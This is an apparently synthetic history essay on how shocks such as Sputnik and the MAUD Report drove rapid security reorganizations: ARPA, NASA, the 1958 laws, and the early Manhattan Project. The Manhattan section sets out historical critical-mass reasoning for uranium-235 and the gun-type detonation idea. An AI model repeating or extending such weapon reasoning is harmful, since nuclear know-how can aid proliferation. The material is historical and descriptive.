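# Sputnik and other shocks that led security establishments to reorganize quickly

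## What counts as a shock and as a rapid reorganization

A country's security establishment consists of its armed forces and intelligence services, the ministries and research bodies that support them, and the officials and legislators who direct and pay for them. It usually changes slowly. Budgets change little from year to year, each service protects its missions, and a plan for a new agency can go unused for years. After a few events, however, governments have created agencies, merged departments or multiplied budgets within months or a few years. The familiar example is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Within a year, the United States had created a military research agency and a civilian space agency.

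It is puzzling that security establishments reorganize quickly after a shock through the same committees, staffs and rules that had left warnings unaddressed for years. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, most people in US aviation knew that airport security was lax, as the political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, and specialists did not consider rushing a cockpit a new method. Little came of that knowledge. Weeks after the attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, a set of criminal-law and intelligence-gathering powers, many of which conservatives had wanted for years. Joly and Richter, in *Punctuated equilibrium theory and foreign policy*, make the general point that the arrangements that normally keep new issues from getting attention also produce occasional bursts of attention, and with them disproportionately large shifts in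 policy.

### The two terms, and five outcomes

A shock is a sudden event, or sudden news of one, that makes officials doubt that existing security arrangements are adequate. If nobody detects a foreign weapons test, there is no shock until officials learn of it. A secret report three months later may then be a severe shock, even if the public never hears of it. The doubt can also rest on a mistake, since officials who overestimate a rival react to their estimate. Some scholars define shocks much more broadly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists recessions, swings in public opinion and court rulings among the things rival theories have treated as shocks. Almost any change could be traced to a shock under that definition, so the narrower one is more useful here.

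A reorganization is a change in who holds authority, staff or money: a new body, a merger, a new command, or a large and lasting shift of budget or doctrine. Speeches and commissions of inquiry don't qualify. Some new laws don't either, because DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after a disaster only send some extra money to existing programmes. Reorganizations come in five forms, which governments often combine.

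| Outcome | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New agency | A body that did not exist gets its own head, staff and budget | NASA, 1958 |
| Merger | Existing bodies move under one head, perhaps with little new money | US Department of Homeland Security, 2002 |
| Temporary task force | People from several bodies work under joint direction on one job, then disband | Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme of 2020 |
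| Budget surge | Existing bodies keep their shape and receive far more money | US defence spending after June 1950 |
| Change of doctrine | Planners prepare for a different kind of war or threat | Chinese military planning after the Gulf War of 1991 |

Doctrinal change is the hardest of these to identify, since doctrine can change while every office keeps its name. *Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner 2012) summarizes the political scientist Peter Hall's distinction between routine adjustments, changes in the instruments that serve an agreed goal, and changes in the goal itself. An army that buys more tanks has made an adjustment, and one that replaces tanks with missiles has changed its instruments. An army that decides it must prepare for a different war altogether has changed its doctrine in the full sense.

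### Executive orders and statutes

Many of the best-documented cases are American, and their timing depends on the legal distinction between statutes and executive orders. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over the president's veto. An executive order is a written directive that the president issues alone. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021) explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, although lawyers widely accept that they have it. An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on authority that Congress has delegated.

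Presidents can issue executive orders very quickly. A draft usually goes through the White House budget office, the interested agencies and the Justice Department, often with three rounds of comments, but the law sets no penalty for skipping these steps, and presidents have skipped them for important orders. The document's label also matters little. There are more than 20 kinds of presidential directive, including memoranda to agencies and proclamations to the wider public, according to Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins*.

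A successor can undo an executive order by signing another. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009. A president also cannot use an order to spend more than Congress has appropriated. A president can therefore set up a task force from existing staff in a day, but a large agency with its own budget eventually needs Congress to fund it.

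Congress can also make an order harder to undo by writing its terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions against Russia. Richards explains that a president who wants to end the measures must then follow the statute's procedure instead of simply revoking them.

### Speed, depth and durability

Speed is the number of days from the shock to the first formal order, to the statute, and to the day the new body opens, each counted separately. These intervals can differ greatly. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, existed in law from late 2002 but opened in 2003. If officials learn of an event late, the count starts when they learn of it. Two years to the first binding order or statute is a reasonable limit for "rapid", because Birkland looks for an event's effects over that period. He concedes that some effects arrive and fade much faster while others take far longer,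 so the limit is a convention and some cases will be borderline.

Depth is the amount of authority, staff and money that moves. The three need separate entries, since a merger can transfer many people without new money and a budget surge can double spending without giving anyone a new power. The entry for authority should show who has gained the power to give or block orders, and the entry for money should show the change from the previous year after inflation. In an early and extreme case, Baumgartner reports that US federal spending rose from $134 million to $332 million in a single year around the outbreak of the War of 1812, in 2010 dollars. He also found that total spending has been remarkably stable since 1947 while individual categories kept jumping, so most surges are not visible in the total.

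Durability is how much of a reorganization survives ten years later. It should be measured separately because government agencies are abolished more often than their reputation suggests. Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62 per cent of the US agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and that an agency's opponents coming to power was one of the main causes. An agency's work may continue after the agency is gone, though. A note in *Adverse consequences of the politics of agency design for presidential management* records that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lost its separate identity in 1999, when its functions moved into the State Department. An agency's name, functions and funding may therefore last for different lengths of time. Higher spending can be the most lasting change. After the Civil War, federal spending per head settled at more than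 five times its level two generations earlier.

### Three theories of sudden change

Political scientists have three well-known accounts of how events lead to policy change, all developed outside the study of security. Birkland based his on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, according to the publisher's description of *After Disaster*. John Kingdon interviewed people in US health and transport policy. Researchers have tested the third account, by Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, mostly on domestic policy. The three accounts differ over what a shock needs to change policy. Birkland stresses publicity, Kingdon a proposal that already exists, and Baumgartner and Jones a backlog of neglected problems.

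Birkland defines a **focusing event** as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or points to possible future harm. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. He calls such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 does not meet these criteria, even though it dominated the agendas of Congress and the press, because experts had expected a pandemic and it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. They add that events gain force when they are severe and when officials can plausibly say that no one could have foreseen them, which shifts the blame to chance.

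Birkland's account implies that a security shock will immediately and sharply increase press and legislative attention, prompt many rival explanations, and revive old proposals with the event as their new justification. Birkland writes that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but that there is no guarantee it will do either, which makes the theory hard to refute. The theory is easier to test on secret events, because an event known only to a few officials should not have these effects. A large reorganization that followed one would need another explanation.

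Kingdon's account starts from the "garbage can" model of organizations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this as a model in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon's version has **three streams**. The problem stream holds the conditions competing for officials' attention, the policy stream holds proposals, and the politics stream holds party strength, interest groups and the national mood. A **policy window** is the short period in which a recognized problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. Someone Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur then has to join them.

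The testable part of Kingdon's account is the order of events. Attention moves on before anyone can work through the options from scratch, so a solution may have to exist before the problem becomes urgent. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that most policy windows close with nothing done. The account therefore implies that a rapid reorganization will follow a plan drafted before the shock, and that a shock without a plan or a champion will fade. A major agency that officials first designed after the shock would be evidence against the account. It also applies to one-party states, with changes. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg write in *Alive and Kicking at 40* that autocracies tend to respond to problems more selectively unless the ruler's survival is at stake, and that a proposal's success there depends largely on whether people expect the leader to approve.

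**Punctuated equilibrium** is Baumgartner and Jones's term for long periods of stable policy broken by short bursts of large change. Their main evidence comes from budgets. Baumgartner plotted the yearly changes in about sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008. The great majority fell between a 5 per cent cut and a 15 per cent rise, but some increases were so large that he had to group all those above 150 per cent to fit the graph on a page. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found a common pattern of budget change across many Western democracies in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*.

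In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that limited attention and friction keep budget changes from following a bell curve, with plenty of moderate changes and almost no enormous ones. Changes would follow that curve if officials started from last year's figure and adjusted it for many separate pressures, giving each roughly its due. But officials can watch only a few indicators, and they go on trusting these after they have stopped being useful. Problems elsewhere grow until no one can ignore them, and then officials overcorrect. Friction is the difficulty of getting committees, agencies and parties to agree. A weak signal is not worth the fight, so little happens. When the signal is strong, opponents may give up or even join the supporters, and the response can be larger than the signal warrants.

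They turned the friction part into a simulation. Each period brings a random signal S, drawn from a bell curve, and the response R follows a simple rule:

- R = βS, if the signal together with the backlog from earlier periods exceeds a threshold C;
- R = λβS, if it does not.

Here β scales the response and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a weak signal that gets through. The unanswered part is added to the backlog, though later signals in the opposite direction can cancel it. In a simulation of a million periods, any appreciable friction produced many tiny changes and a few huge ones. Changes in real budgets were even more extreme, which Jones and Baumgartner attribute mostly to limited attention and bandwagons, both left out of the simulation.

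**Kurtosis** is the usual measure of this shape. It is computed by taking each change's distance from the average in standard deviations, raising it to the fourth power, and averaging the results. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A change five standard deviations from the average counts 625 times as much as a change one standard deviation away, so a high score means that rare, very large changes account for much of the variation. In another simulation by Jones and Baumgartner, decision makers who weighed five indicators equally produced a kurtosis of 2.94, and those who put 80 per cent of the weight on one indicator produced 5.65. Specialists still disagree about whether L-kurtosis, a variant that works better with small samples, captures what the theory is about (Workman and Thomas 2024). Both measures describe a large set of changes and cannot show whether one particular reorganization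 was a punctuation.

Jones and Baumgartner argue that outside events cannot explain the overall pattern of jumps, even if any single jump has an obvious outside cause, because pressures from many independent sources would add up to something near a bell curve. In their theory, the pattern has to come from inside government, where the vetoes and habits that block warnings also let needed corrections accumulate until a shock releases them. A particular case should therefore show ignored warnings, then a response larger than the event alone would seem to justify, then a lasting new level instead of a return to the old one. A reorganization in proportion to its trigger, or one that faded within a few years, would fit the theory badly.

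Punctuated equilibrium theory also implies that governments that handle information poorly will go longer without changing policy and then change it more sharply. The evidence for this is thin but supportive. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015) found a modest fall in the kurtosis of Brazil's budget changes after its transition to democracy, and linked it to a democracy's greater capacity to process information. Military and intelligence budgets might then be expected to change more sharply than most, because few outsiders can inspect them even in a democracy.

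## How Sputnik led to ARPA and NASA within a year

Sputnik comes close to Birkland's idea of a focusing event because it was sudden, it suggested possible future harm, and most officials learned of it at about the same time as everyone else. On the evening of Friday, 4 October 1957, the American geophysicist Lloyd Berkner learned of the launch through a *New York Times* reporter at a reception in the Soviet embassy in Washington. According to NASA's *Sputnik Night*, he called for quiet and announced it to the room. Neil McElroy, who became Secretary of Defense five days later, heard the news while visiting the Army's rocket team in Huntsville, Alabama.

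Sputnik was a 184-pound metal sphere with a radio transmitter and no scientific instruments. The rocket was the worrying part, because one that could lift that weight into orbit could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Specialists had less reason to be surprised, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both promised in 1955 to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme running from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Begley's *The Real Sputnik Story* counts at least 20 Soviet announcements of space plans since 1951.

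President Eisenhower saw an advantage in the launch. NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air* describes his conversation on 8 October with Donald Quarles, a senior Defense Department official. Sputnik had crossed many borders without a diplomatic protest, which helped establish that satellites could fly over other countries. Eisenhower asked about an American reconnaissance satellite, and the next day he told reporters that Sputnik posed no additional threat. But Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began planning an investigation on the night of the launch, according to one of his aides.

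On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik II, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. Four days later Eisenhower announced on television that James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would become his science adviser. Johnson's hearings opened on 25 November, and 73 witnesses testified. On 6 December, while the hearings continued, the Navy tried to launch a small satellite in front of television cameras. Its Vanguard rocket rose about four feet, fell back and exploded. The government was partly responsible for this public failure. The original schedule called for a series of test flights before any serious attempt to reach orbit, but American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (2017) recounts how an early test became the American answer to the Soviet Union.

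### How alarmed Americans were

Early polls show a milder public reaction than the national hysteria that popular accounts often describe. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them at a meeting a year later, recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). In one national survey, 13 per cent of people thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level. In a Minnesota poll, 65 per cent believed that their country could put up its own satellite within 30 days. Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite, and a survey in Baltimore found that understanding barely improved afterwards, despite heavy press coverage. Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it was in Washington, where officials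 took their cue from the newspapers and overestimated the public's interest.

Other polls showed more worry. American Heritage cites a Gallup survey in which half of Americans thought the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles. By early 1958, more than a third thought it could destroy most American cities within hours. These figures don't contradict Michael's, because people can be unconcerned about a satellite and still fear missiles, and because politicians and magazines had spent months warning them by then. Eisenhower's approval also fell, from almost 80 per cent in late 1956 to 50 per cent in late 1957. But there was also a mild recession that year, as well as the confrontation over school desegregation in Little Rock, so Sputnik can't account for the whole drop.

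Alarm therefore seems to have been strongest among officials, legislators and journalists, who believed that the public shared it. They also had to consider foreign opinion. On 17 October 1957 the U.S. Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* reported that Sputnik had severely damaged American prestige and made allies worry about the military balance. Eisenhower conceded in January 1958 that most people in government had not expected so strong a psychological effect. Historians tend to agree with his judgement of the military danger but fault him for overlooking the psychological effect.

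### What the government already had

The United States already had most of the parts of a space agency. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian body that Congress created in 1915 to study flight, had about 8,000 employees, a research budget of more than $100 million, and laboratories in Virginia, Ohio and California.

The armed services had the rockets. In September 1956, an Army team under the German-born engineer Wernher von Braun fired one 682 miles high. Its last stage might have reached orbit, but the Army had filled the nose with sand because the Navy held the satellite assignment. The day after Sputnik, von Braun told McElroy that he could launch a satellite in 60 days. He did not receive the order until November, and his team launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, 84 days later, on 31 January 1958.

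Eisenhower's cautious space policy also predated Sputnik. In the first half of the 1950s, his administration had settled on modest spending and a scientific satellite kept apart from weapons. The USAF Historical Division Liaison Office's *An Air Force History of Space Activities, 1945–1959* (1964) blames this policy for the late American start. It argues that critics were wrong to blame "service bickering", since the White House and the Defense Department had repeatedly turned down the services' satellite proposals. An Air Force historian had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the sand in the Army's rocket supports it.

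The least visible asset was the Bureau of the Budget, the president's office for reviewing spending and, since 1939, for planning the organization of the executive branch. Finan (2023), in *The Budget Bureau's Administrative Doctrine and the Creation of an Independent NASA*, reconstructs its part from drafts, memoranda and interviews. A staff of about 20 had spent years redesigning agencies and had arrived at an informal doctrine with three rules:

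- Use existing institutions where possible instead of adding new ones.
- Leave managers free to arrange their own agency and its dealings with other agencies.
- Give all of an agency's legal powers to a single head who answers to the president.

None of this was a plan for a space agency. William Finan Jr., the historian's father, headed that staff. He later said that even the programme's main purposes were still a matter of speculation when his people began work. Their rules for building any kind of agency turned out to be enough.

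### ARPA: an agency by directive

McElroy acted first. On 20 November 1957, 47 days after the launch, he told a congressional committee that he wanted a new agency in his department for satellites, space research and missile defence. It would rank above the Army, Navy and Air Force so that it could control their rivalry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would have accepted an office that made policy, but they objected to one that developed systems and signed contracts, because they thought it would make it harder to bring new weapons into use. McElroy overruled them and established the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) by departmental directive on 7 February 1958, 126 days after Sputnik.

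The directive's legal basis was uncertain. McElroy's general counsel had advised him that a 1949 law already let him rearrange the department's non-combat functions. Both houses of Congress disagreed but did not want to slow him down, so they gave him the authority in a law that Eisenhower approved on 12 February, five days after the directive. The law let the Secretary of Defense run advanced weapons research indefinitely, but space projects outside that field for only one year. Congress wanted projects such as Vanguard to continue while it decided who should run the space program.

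ARPA was able to start operating by May because it was small. It had no laboratories. A research institute under contract supplied about 40 of its staff, led by the physicist Herbert York, and it spent most of its money through the military services' own technical and procurement offices.

### The contest over space

Meanwhile, almost every organization with a plausible claim to the larger programme sought control of it. Von Braun and the Army's rocket commander, John Medaris, argued that civilian control would cause delays because the military already had the engineers and test sites. The Air Force wanted a broad military role in space, including human flight. On 10 December it announced a Directorate of Astronautics, but cancelled it three days later under pressure from McElroy's office, which saw the name as a bid for popular support. Quarles proposed that the Defense Department lead and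 that the NACA solve research problems for it. Some members of Congress favoured the Atomic Energy Commission, and Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted a Department of Science and Technology. The NACA's leaders, who thought the agency's survival was at stake, claimed that its 1915 charter already covered space.

Eisenhower wanted a space programme under civilian control, with limited spending. He was wary of giving the Pentagon another huge enterprise, and a civilian programme would show other countries that American aims were peaceful. He had little interest in prestige. When Republican leaders discussed a moon shot with him in February, he said he would rather have a good Redstone, an Army missile, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon".

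Killian spoke for scientists who feared that military control would narrow research to military aims. Finan writes that Killian had recommended a civilian agency by mid-December. Yet according to NASA's chronology, Killian sent Eisenhower a memorandum on 30 December that proposed a central space laboratory under the Defense Department and also gave the option of expanding the NACA. The choice between civilian and military control was probably more open that winter than it looked in hindsight.

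Johnson saw an issue that mattered to the country and could also help his party and his career. His subcommittee's 17-point plan in January included a civilian space agency, from which the Pentagon's allies in Congress learned that the majority leader might oppose them. A Republican president and the leading Democrat in the Senate wanted much the same institution for different reasons.

In late December Killian had asked the Budget Bureau to plan the organization, and by early February its staff had compared four options. They rejected the Defense Department because civilian research had little to do with its mission, and the Atomic Energy Commission because it dealt with only one form of energy, while rockets would burn chemical fuel. They thought science and technology was not a sound basis for a department, which would also take too long to set up. That left the NACA as the core of a new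 agency. Finan cites an earlier researcher, Enid Bok, who thought the Bureau went through the alternatives partly to strengthen the case for a choice it already favoured.

The Bureau of the Budget did not want to keep the NACA as it was. A committee of scientists and engineers ran it, and Killian and his advisers at first wanted the space agency to work the same way. Finan's staff thought a committee would be too slow and that the NACA's leaders had no experience of such a politically charged programme. Killian came to agree, reasoning that so much money required an organization clearly responsible to the president. On 5 March Eisenhower approved a single director, saying that research committees had failed to control money, and asked for a bill by early April.

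Histories of NASA often credit that bill to Paul Dembling, the NACA's lawyer, who said its terms came from his draft. Finan disputes this. He is defending his father's reputation, but the surviving drafts support his account of the agency's structure. Dembling's first version, of 25 February, amended the 1915 law, mentioned no new agency and let the old board keep appointing the director. The Bureau's version created a new agency under a presidential appointee, abolished the NACA and transferred its staff and property to the new agency. Finan still names Dembling as one of the main drafters of the sections on the agency's functions and powers.

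The Bureau's team began writing on 18 March and had a fifth draft by 24 March. It kept the Defense Department out of the drafting group because the department would have needed time to settle its own disagreements and would then have asked for drastic changes. On 26 March the Bureau sent the draft to ten agencies and gave them until noon on 31 March to comment. Quarles asked that the new agency serve the military as the NACA had done, and the Bureau refused. Eisenhower sent the bill to Congress on 2 April, 180 days after the launch.

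In the hearings, Defense Department witnesses accepted a civilian agency and concentrated on protecting their own research. Congress agreed to protect it, and the Space Act left the department in charge of work tied to weapons, military operations and national defence. The military therefore lost control of the overall programme but kept a role in space. The House also insisted on a liaison committee between the agency and the department, although the Bureau thought it useless.

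The last dispute was over a policy board. The Senate wanted a strong one, but Eisenhower thought it would usurp his authority. On 7 July Johnson suggested that the president chair it, and Eisenhower agreed. He signed the Act on 29 July, 298 days after Sputnik. Within a few years the board had fallen into disuse, and the liaison committee did not last either.

The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October 1958, 362 days after Sputnik's launch, with 8,240 staff and about $340 million. Some 8,000 of the staff came from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA). The money, part of which came from other agencies' space projects, was roughly three times the NACA's research budget. NASA was therefore only partly a new organization, and its funding and chain of command changed more than its staff.

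### What became of ARPA

ARPA controlled the military's space projects for about eight months. On the day NASA opened, Eisenhower ordered civilian space projects and their funds transferred to the new agency. ARPA lost projects including a launch vehicle from von Braun's team and, in 1959, a weather satellite. Van Atta estimates in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* that about half of ARPA's staff left for NASA or returned to the services. York recalled that people at ARPA had understood from the start that the space role was temporary. In September 1959 ARPA lost military space work too, when McElroy made the Air Force responsible for developing and launching all the Defense Department's space boosters.

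ARPA then became a different kind of organization. Its largest programme in the 1960s was research on missile defence. Another developed satellites and seismic methods for detecting nuclear tests, which helped the United States monitor the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for information processing, whose first director, J. C. R. Licklider, backed interactive computing. The office later built the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. York thought losing the space programme had made room for this work. The agency, now called DARPA, has survived by giving up much of what it was founded to do.

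### Two more laws

Congress passed two other major laws that summer. The Defense Reorganization Act, which Eisenhower signed on 6 August, gave the Secretary of Defense more power over the separate services. It also created a Director of Defense Research and Engineering with authority over all the department's research, including ARPA's. York was the first to hold the post.

Most of the case for this law was older than Sputnik. Congress had already strengthened the Secretary's office in 1949 and 1953. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *American Chieftains* notes that Air Force leaders called for a reorganization at Senate hearings in 1956 and 1957 because they believed a stronger Secretary would favour their service. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records Eisenhower's complaint that he often had to settle disputes that should have ended at the Defense Department. After the launch, critics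 blamed rivalry between the services for the lag in missiles and space, which added another reason to reorganize.

The National Defense Education Act, which became law on 2 September, is an even clearer case of a policy window. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, describes its origins in the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983). The Senate had repeatedly passed bills for federal aid to schools, but they had all failed in the House, where opponents raised fears about federal control, race and religion. Shortly after the launch, McClure wrote a memo to his chairman, Lister Hill, arguing that this was their opportunity. In the House, Carl Elliott was already holding hearings on education when the news came. WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* quotes a colleague who remembered Elliott wanting to hurry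 back to Washington because this was their chance.

McClure chose the word "defense" for the bill's title. He thought the name was horrible but that nobody could attack it. Elliott's side then turned the House debate into a choice between scholarships and loans. They let opponents defeat the scholarships, and the rest of the bill passed easily. The Act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. McClure was proud of having the idea first, though he admitted that somebody else would probably have had it within a week.

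### Did Sputnik cause these changes or speed them up?

The answer differs for each of the four.

| Change | Formal step | Days after launch | What existed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA | Directive, 7 February 1958 | 126 | Complaints about rivalry between the services |
| NASA | Statute, 29 July 1958 | 298 | The NACA, military rockets, a civilian satellite policy, the Bureau's doctrine |
| Defense Reorganization Act | Statute, 6 August 1958 | 306 | A decade of similar reforms and a willing president |
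| National Defense Education Act | Statute, 2 September 1958 | 333 | Bills that had passed the Senate and failed in the House |

Sputnik probably only hastened the defence reorganization, since Eisenhower wanted it anyway and Congress had been moving in that direction since 1949. It did more than hasten the education law, because the House had blocked such bills for years and might have continued to.

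ARPA has the best claim to be a direct product of the shock. The Air Force history calls it newly conceived when McElroy described it that November, and mentions no earlier design. This doesn't fit well with Kingdon's account, in which the solution usually exists before the problem becomes urgent. ARPA may have been an exception because it needed little more than a directive, a few dozen people and money that the services would mostly spend.

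NASA was partly a product of Sputnik and partly of what came before it. Nobody had a finished plan for the agency in October 1957, but its civilian character came from Eisenhower's earlier policy, its structure from the Bureau's doctrine, and nearly all its people from the NACA. NASA's size and timing are harder to explain without Sputnik. Eisenhower disliked paying for space, and the NACA had little reason to accept its own abolition until other agencies threatened to take over the field.

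If the Army had been allowed to put a satellite on its rocket in September 1956 and had reached orbit, the United States would have had the same laboratories, engineers and quarrels between the services. But McElroy would have had a much weaker case for overruling the Joint Chiefs, and Johnson would have had little to investigate.

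## How expert estimates launched the Manhattan Project without a public event

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began without a public event such as an enemy weapons test. Officials changed their minds because a British committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb could be ready in time for the war, and only a small circle of scientists and officials knew of that conclusion. Most members of Congress did not know they were funding the project, so Birkland's theory of focusing events can't explain this reorganization.

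### Einstein's letter and the Uranium Committee

Shortly before Christmas 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split into two roughly equal pieces when struck by neutrons. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that this process, which Frisch named fission, released a great deal of energy. It also released neutrons, which could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Such a reaction could supply power if controlled and might explode if not. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's short history (Gosling, 1999), Niels Bohr brought the news to New York in January 1939, and American physicists were soon looking for a chain reaction.

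The Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The Carnegie Endowment's *Einstein's Nuclear Warning* (2005) reprints it. Einstein thought a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was almost certain to be achieved, but bombs were "much less certain". He imagined a boat carrying one into a port, and warned that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. He asked Roosevelt to choose someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, look after uranium supplies and, if necessary, raise money from private donors.

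Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's, delivered the letter on 11 October. According to Sachs, whom the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes on his blog Nuclear Secrecy, Roosevelt agreed that the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up". Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Within weeks the committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for experiments. The first government money, $6,000, arrived in February 1940.

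Szilard and his friends found this pace maddening, but it was not an absurd response to the letter, which gave no size, price or date for a bomb. Even Enrico Fermi, who was leading the experiments that the money paid for, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939.

### How much uranium a bomb would need

More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Fermi hoped to get a reaction from the rare uranium-235 by slowing the neutrons down, but that required a pile of material far too big for a bomb. The pile would also react too slowly, so the uranium would blow itself apart before releasing much energy.

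In March 1940 Frisch and another refugee physicist in Britain, Rudolf Peierls, considered a lump of nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons instead. Their memorandum, which appears under the names of Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, works out the critical mass, the smallest amount that will explode, in a few steps:

- A sphere reaches its critical size when fission produces surplus neutrons as fast as they escape through the surface. Frisch and Peierls put the critical radius at 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus.
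- They assumed that each nucleus presents a target of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, known as its cross-section. This made the average distance 2.6 centimetres and the critical radius 2.1 centimetres.
- At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, such a sphere weighs about 600 grams.

With fast neutrons, the number of neutrons would grow by a factor of about 2.7 every four billionths of a second, while the same growth with slow neutrons would take at least a ten-thousandth of a second. A fast reaction could therefore release a useful share of its energy before the metal flew apart.

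The weak point in Frisch and Peierls's estimate was the cross-section, which nobody had measured for fast neutrons. The critical radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section, and the mass rises with the cube of the radius, so halving the assumed cross-section would multiply the critical mass by eight. They correctly named the critical size as their one real uncertainty. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) concludes that their figure for the critical mass was far too low but their analysis was fundamentally sound.

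The British government set up a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to examine the question. Its members wrote in their July 1941 report that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief" (MAUD Committee, 1941). They raised the estimate of the uranium-235 needed to 25 pounds and asked industrial firms how long production would take. They described setting off the bomb by firing two pieces of uranium together in a gun weighing no more than a ton. To separate the uranium-235, they proposed gaseous diffusion, in which a uranium gas passes through very fine mesh and the lighter atoms get through slightly more easily. They admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale.

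| | Einstein, August 1939 | Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | MAUD Committee, July 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | A large mass of uranium | Critical mass of about a pound of uranium-235 | About 25 pounds of uranium-235 per bomb |
| Force | Might destroy a whole port | 1,000 tons of dynamite | 1,800 tons of TNT |
| Delivery | By boat, perhaps not by air | No estimate | By an existing bomber |
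| Cost | No estimate | "Certainly not prohibitive" | £5 million for a plant supplying three bombs a month |
| Time | No estimate | At best, several months to separate the uranium | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 |
| Feasibility | Conceivable | Difficulties "by no means insuperable" | Practicable |
| Request | A contact and some private money | Experiments at once, and production as soon as possible | Highest priority |

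### Why Vannevar Bush acted on the MAUD Report

By 1941 Washington also had an office that could act on such a report. Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution, wanted the government to organize scientists for a war he thought inevitable. In June 1940, with France about to fall, Roosevelt took less than ten minutes to approve his proposal for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which had its own money and absorbed the Uranium Committee. A year later Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) by executive order, with Bush as director, reporting to the president. Bush owed his position partly to the very public shock of the German advance in Europe, but neither the NDRC nor the OSRD began as a bomb project.

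Two American reviews from the same months suggest that the MAUD Report succeeded partly because of its content, and not only because the war had grown worse and Bush now had direct access to Roosevelt. In May 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton suggested scattering radioactive material over enemy territory, though Compton did not expect this before 1943, according to *Report of the Uranium Committee*. His committee also thought uranium might power ships, and expected no bomb before 1945. A second review, on 11 July, offered no prospect of immediate applications. Both reviews disappointed Bush, who wanted evidence that the work would be useful during the war. A draft of the MAUD Report reached him a few days later, and he and his deputy James Conant went to work at once.

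Conant had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war. In September 1941, colleagues showed him plans for a definite weapon. He replied that if such a weapon was possible, the United States had to make it first, and that nothing would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got" (Nuclear Museum, *Moving Forward*, 2014).

On 9 October 1941 Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace, stressing how uncertain they were. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible, but not to begin production without further permission, and said he could find the money. He also restricted policy discussions to a handful of people. Bush had already asked Compton for a third review, with specific questions about critical mass and destructive power. On 6 November Compton's group reported that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235.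 The range was enormous, but a bomb was feasible at either end. The group put the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at $50 million to $100 million.

### Four methods, the Army and Groves

The work was still small in early 1942. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942), dated 9 March, lists contracts totaling about $2.6 million. Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence".

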